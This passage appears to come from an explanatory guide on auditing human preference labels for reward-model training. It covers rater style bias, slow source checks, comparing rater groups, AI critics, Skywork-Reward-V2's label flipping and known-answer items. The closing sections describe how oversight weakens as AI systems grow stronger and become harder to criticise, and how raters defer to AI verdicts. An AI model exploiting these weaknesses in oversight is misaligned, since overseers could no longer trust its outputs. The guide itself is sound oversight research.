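|---|---|---|
| True response is plain | 80% | 50% |
| True response is confident | 94% | 80% |

When both responses have the same tone, raters choose the true one 80% of the time. This falls to 50% when only the false one sounds confident. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 80% corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, for the true response. A confident tone cancels this lead exactly, so it influences these raters as much as correctness does. With 200 labels in each cell, the margins of error are between about three and seven percentage points, so an effect of this size would be obvious.

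The same test works on a reward model and uses no rater time. RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, contains pairs in which the worse response may differ by only a few words that introduce a factual error. In its hard version, the worse response also has the better style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports RM-Bench results for many reward models, including Skywork AI's own. One of the company's earlier models chose correctly 71.9% of the time when the styles matched and 42.1% when the worse response had the better style. The second score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which indicates that style was outweighing substance. The best of the new models trained only on the curated data scored 95.0% and 86.5%. A score like 42.1% is a reason to test the raters for the same bias, although AI models labeled much of the public preference data, so the bias may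 not come from people.

It is hard to change only one property of a response. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer cautiously, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims. Editing a finished response sentence by sentence is safer, if someone confirms that the claims are unchanged. Length is especially hard to change alone, because a longer version has to add either information or padding.

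Raters who favor a cue such as clarity are not always making a mistake. If two responses make the same true claims, a rater is right to pick the clearer one. Pairing a true response with a false one avoids this problem, but requires someone who knows which is true.

### Slow checking with sources

A manager who doesn't suspect any particular error can have a random sample of comparisons judged again with sources, tools and no time limit. Unlike in an ordinary expert audit, the checker need not be more qualified than the raters. If the same people change their labels when they have an hour and a search engine, haste caused the original errors.

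To separate shared errors from independent slips, she also needs several fast labels for each comparison in the sample. In the batch of 1,000 comparisons, raters are right on 85% of the ordinary comparisons and 10% of the misleading ones. Suppose she samples 200 and collects five fast labels for each. If the slow check is always right, it will contradict all five raters on about 12 comparisons. Independent slips would make all five raters wrong on an ordinary comparison in only about one in 70 samples of this size, so she can treat nearly every case as a shared error. At 20 minutes per slow check and three minutes per extra fast label, the work takes about 107 hours.

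*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people on Prolific check the facts in 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's language model, Gemini. It compared their ratings with reference labels from high-quality raters. The participants could search online and completed about 25 ratings an hour. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If each rating had an independent 75.1% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to fail on the same sentences, although some of the shortfall may come from ties, which the study counted as "inaccurate", and from mistakes in the reference labels.

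Tools can greatly change the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. Before this training, the reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
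| Also a description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them, so the choice of set could explain the 0.4-point gain from ordinary labeling, but not the 3.2-point gain. In another comparison, people without AI tools matched the carefully verified labels on 81% of objective questions.

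Some tools introduce new shared errors. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence. An assistant that showed only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, at least on the sentences where the AI was unsure. This benefit disappeared as raters gained experience, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

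Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem in a set of 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, unsafe plans and factual accuracy. In one condition, three raters judged each question after seeing up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The majority's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the model's confidence to discourage deference. They caution that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the change.

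A slow checker should therefore have access to sources and calculators, but should not see an AI model's verdict until she has recorded her own. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether research guidance from a model helps people check that model's own answers, and concluded that useful assistance is hard to design.

Checkers who have time and access to sources will still make some mistakes. For example, a search for how wings work turns up a false explanation as well as the true one, and a checker who remembers the false one from school may stop at the first page that confirms it. The manager can reduce this risk by asking checkers to find the best source supporting each response before choosing between the responses.

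### A second group of raters

Engineers and people without technical training would make different mistakes on the wing comparison, so having both groups label it would reveal the problem. The manager needs to compare their answers item by item. Reporting a separate agreement rate for each group, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would not reveal the split if one group were right on 10% of the misleading comparisons and the other on 90%, because both groups would have the same agreement rate in the 1,000-comparison batch.

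Suppose five people in each group label every comparison, and the manager picks out those on which the two majorities differ. She will find about 98 of the 100 misleading comparisons, along with 47 ordinary ones that one majority got wrong. If she keeps only the comparisons on which the two groups favour opposite responses, each by at least four to one, the list shrinks to about 84 misleading comparisons and three ordinary ones. An expert can then find most of the shared errors in the batch by reviewing fewer than 90 comparisons.

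Collecting ten labels per comparison is expensive, so it makes more sense to do it for a sample than for a whole batch. A sample of 200 comparisons would need 2,000 labels, or 100 hours of work at three minutes per label. The manager would expect about 17 misleading comparisons on the strict list.

The second group should differ from the first in whatever the manager thinks might be causing errors. If she suspects the instructions, she can give a rewritten version to similar people. If she suspects a gap in knowledge, she should use specialists. Changing everything at once is more likely to produce a difference, but makes that difference harder to explain.

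Disagreement between the groups does not show which one is right, or even that either is wrong, because they may interpret "helpful" differently or one may value brevity more. Someone has to read the disputed comparisons and decide whether the disagreement is about a fact, an instruction or taste. The check also fails when both groups still believe the same false explanation they learned at school. The engineers in this example are useful because their training corrected it.

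### When a model contradicts unanimous raters

An AI model can cheaply provide a second opinion on every comparison in the batch. The manager then sends an expert the comparisons where the raters were unanimous but the model's output differs from their choice. Audits of split votes miss these cases.

The model must not have learned the raters' error. In the 1,000-comparison batch, three raters are unanimous on about 629 comparisons, and 12% of those labels are wrong. The table compares two models. The first is right on 80% of every kind of comparison. The second is equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but, like the raters, is right on only 10% of the misleading ones.

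| | Independent model | Model with the raters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons sent to the expert | 171 | 120 |
| Wrong labels among them | 61 | 10 |
| Share wrong | 35% | 8% |

The independent model nearly triples the expert's chance of finding a wrong label. The other model does worse than picking unanimous comparisons at random, because it agrees with the raters where they are wrong. A reward model trained on the raters' own labels is therefore unsuitable, and a model with access to a search engine or trained on carefully checked labels is a better choice.

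Models and people make somewhat different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of an AI model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A second AI model is therefore likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, and even at 0.41, the errors of people and models overlap a good deal.

McAleese and colleagues tried something close to this check on ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on responses that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the response with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" responses without seeing a criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

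A second opinion from an ordinary rater would therefore have missed most of what the critic helped people find. But the two figures may not cover comparable responses, because the critic had flagged those in the first group as suspicious. AI critics also invent problems, and some reviewers may have accepted a false one. Each original rating came from only one contractor, so the experiment did not test labels that several raters had agreed on.

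To keep the expert from deferring to the raters or the model, the manager can hide the raters' labels and the model's verdict. The manager can also mix in comparisons on which the raters were unanimous and the model agreed with them. This keeps the expert from knowing which labels are under suspicion and gives an estimate of how many errors the model missed.

### Corrected labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

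Liu, Zeng and colleagues used disagreement with a model on a far larger scale. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and tried to separate good labels from bad ones. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators first verified a small share of the pairs. The annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims and an AI model to run code, but they were not allowed to leave the whole judgment to AI.

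The researchers trained a reward model on labels that AI models had produced with the help of the verified examples. They then tested the reward model against the verified labels and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each mistake. AI models labeled these pairs, again using verified examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the researchers moved to the remaining tens of millions of pairs and did no further human labeling. They used two reward models, one trained only on verified labels, to help decide which labels to keep and which to flip.

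The researchers sampled the results and asked people whether they agreed with them. They did the same with the decisions their older reward models would have made.

| Reward models used | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
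| The two new models | 86% | 92% |

When an older model contradicted a label, people sided with the model only slightly more than half the time. Using both older models did not help, which fits the finding that models share many errors. With the two new models, people accepted 92% of the flips. The verified labels appear to explain much of this higher acceptance rate. By the eighth round, filtering and flipping labels with human guidance had produced a reward model that averaged 83.0 on benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a version without it.

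The study supports the idea that disagreement with a well-trained model can locate wrong labels, but it does not show that the method works on unanimous human labels. The researchers put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, so the mass flipping in the second stage corrected labels from automatic methods, which may contain obvious mistakes that a panel of raters would not have made. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not rigorously check the discarded pairs and that some of their labels were probably sound.

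The verified labels may themselves contain errors. To save time, the team often had an AI model judge each response correct or incorrect before a person looked at it. Jain and colleagues found that raters tend to defer to such verdicts, so the AI's mistakes could have passed into the verified labels, and from there into both the model trained on them and the human check. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and ten seconds is too short to verify a response.

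The annotations cost an estimated $70,000 at most, which is modest for a dataset of this size. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

### Fresh test items from the current model

The errors these checks find can become known-answer items. If a slow check contradicts five raters about a claim in physics, the manager can add that comparison and its verified answer to next month's test. That answer is based on evidence, whereas the golden questions of Liu and colleagues rely on a reward model's confidence.

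The manager should draw the new items from the current model's responses, since scores on old items can stay high while accuracy on the real work falls. She should also keep some old ones for comparison. A fall on the new items alone shows that the comparisons have become harder, while a fall on both may mean that the raters are tired or careless.

A team also needs to report known-answer results by type of comparison. Suppose a test has ten items in each of four subjects, and raters are right 85% of the time on three subjects and 10% on physics. Their overall score is 66%, which looks like mediocre performance across the board and might lead the team to retrain everyone. The separate scores show that the problem is in physics, which the team can address by finding specialists or requiring raters to check sources.

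More raters cannot make up for a shortage of items. If 50 people answer the same ten physics items and the majority is wrong on seven, the manager has 500 answers but only ten comparisons. With three right out of ten, the 95% interval for the share of physics comparisons the majority gets right is 11% to 60%, and narrowing it requires more comparisons.

If an expert needs half an hour to verify an answer, checking 40 new items a month takes 20 hours. If most raters miss an item, the manager should drop it only after the expert has rechecked the answer and found it wrong or uncertain. If the manager groups items by subject when confident wording is what misleads raters, the errors will be spread across every subject and no single score will stand out.

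### Where better judgments come from, and where they run out

All six checks require either better judgment than the raters usually show or a suspicion about what they miss. Someone must know that the planted claim is false, which of two matched responses is true, or which group of raters was right.

For much preference data, a rater given more time and a search engine can correct many of her own mistakes. She can run programs, check sums, and compare quotations with their sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues classified about three quarters of their pairs as objective, and checking can settle these comparisons. Planting a flaw is also easier than finding one, because the person who plants it knows where it is.

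The manager needs these judgments for only a few hundred comparisons, so she can spend an hour on each even if the ordinary rate is a few minutes. AI models are another source of judgments, since their errors only partly overlap with people's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who could always pick the right one of the two would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

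But the researchers in that study found no reliable way to pick the right one. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever source was better overall. On the remaining 22% of questions, both sources were wrong, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. That share is probably too high for ordinary preference data, since the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models find difficult. However, comparisons of this kind could become more common as developers use language models for harder work.

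In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, competition programming problems were too hard for the available checkers. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a problem, and they could not run the code. They did worse as the problems became harder, and criticism from an AI model did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues knew which program was right only because they had a set of automatic tests. Current models would probably be better critics, but they also write the programs that need checking.

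*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. It is unclear which of these abilities will improve faster. The paper also cites a study of four games that simulate the oversight of AI systems, in which every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

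Someone with enough time could probably still check most of the comparisons that raters see today, so a manager who finds no shared errors should first ask how thoroughly she has looked. For a long mathematical argument or a forecast that nobody can yet verify, she may have no better judgment to compare the labels with. Planting a flaw in the response would still show whether raters notice that flaw, but not whether the original response was sound.
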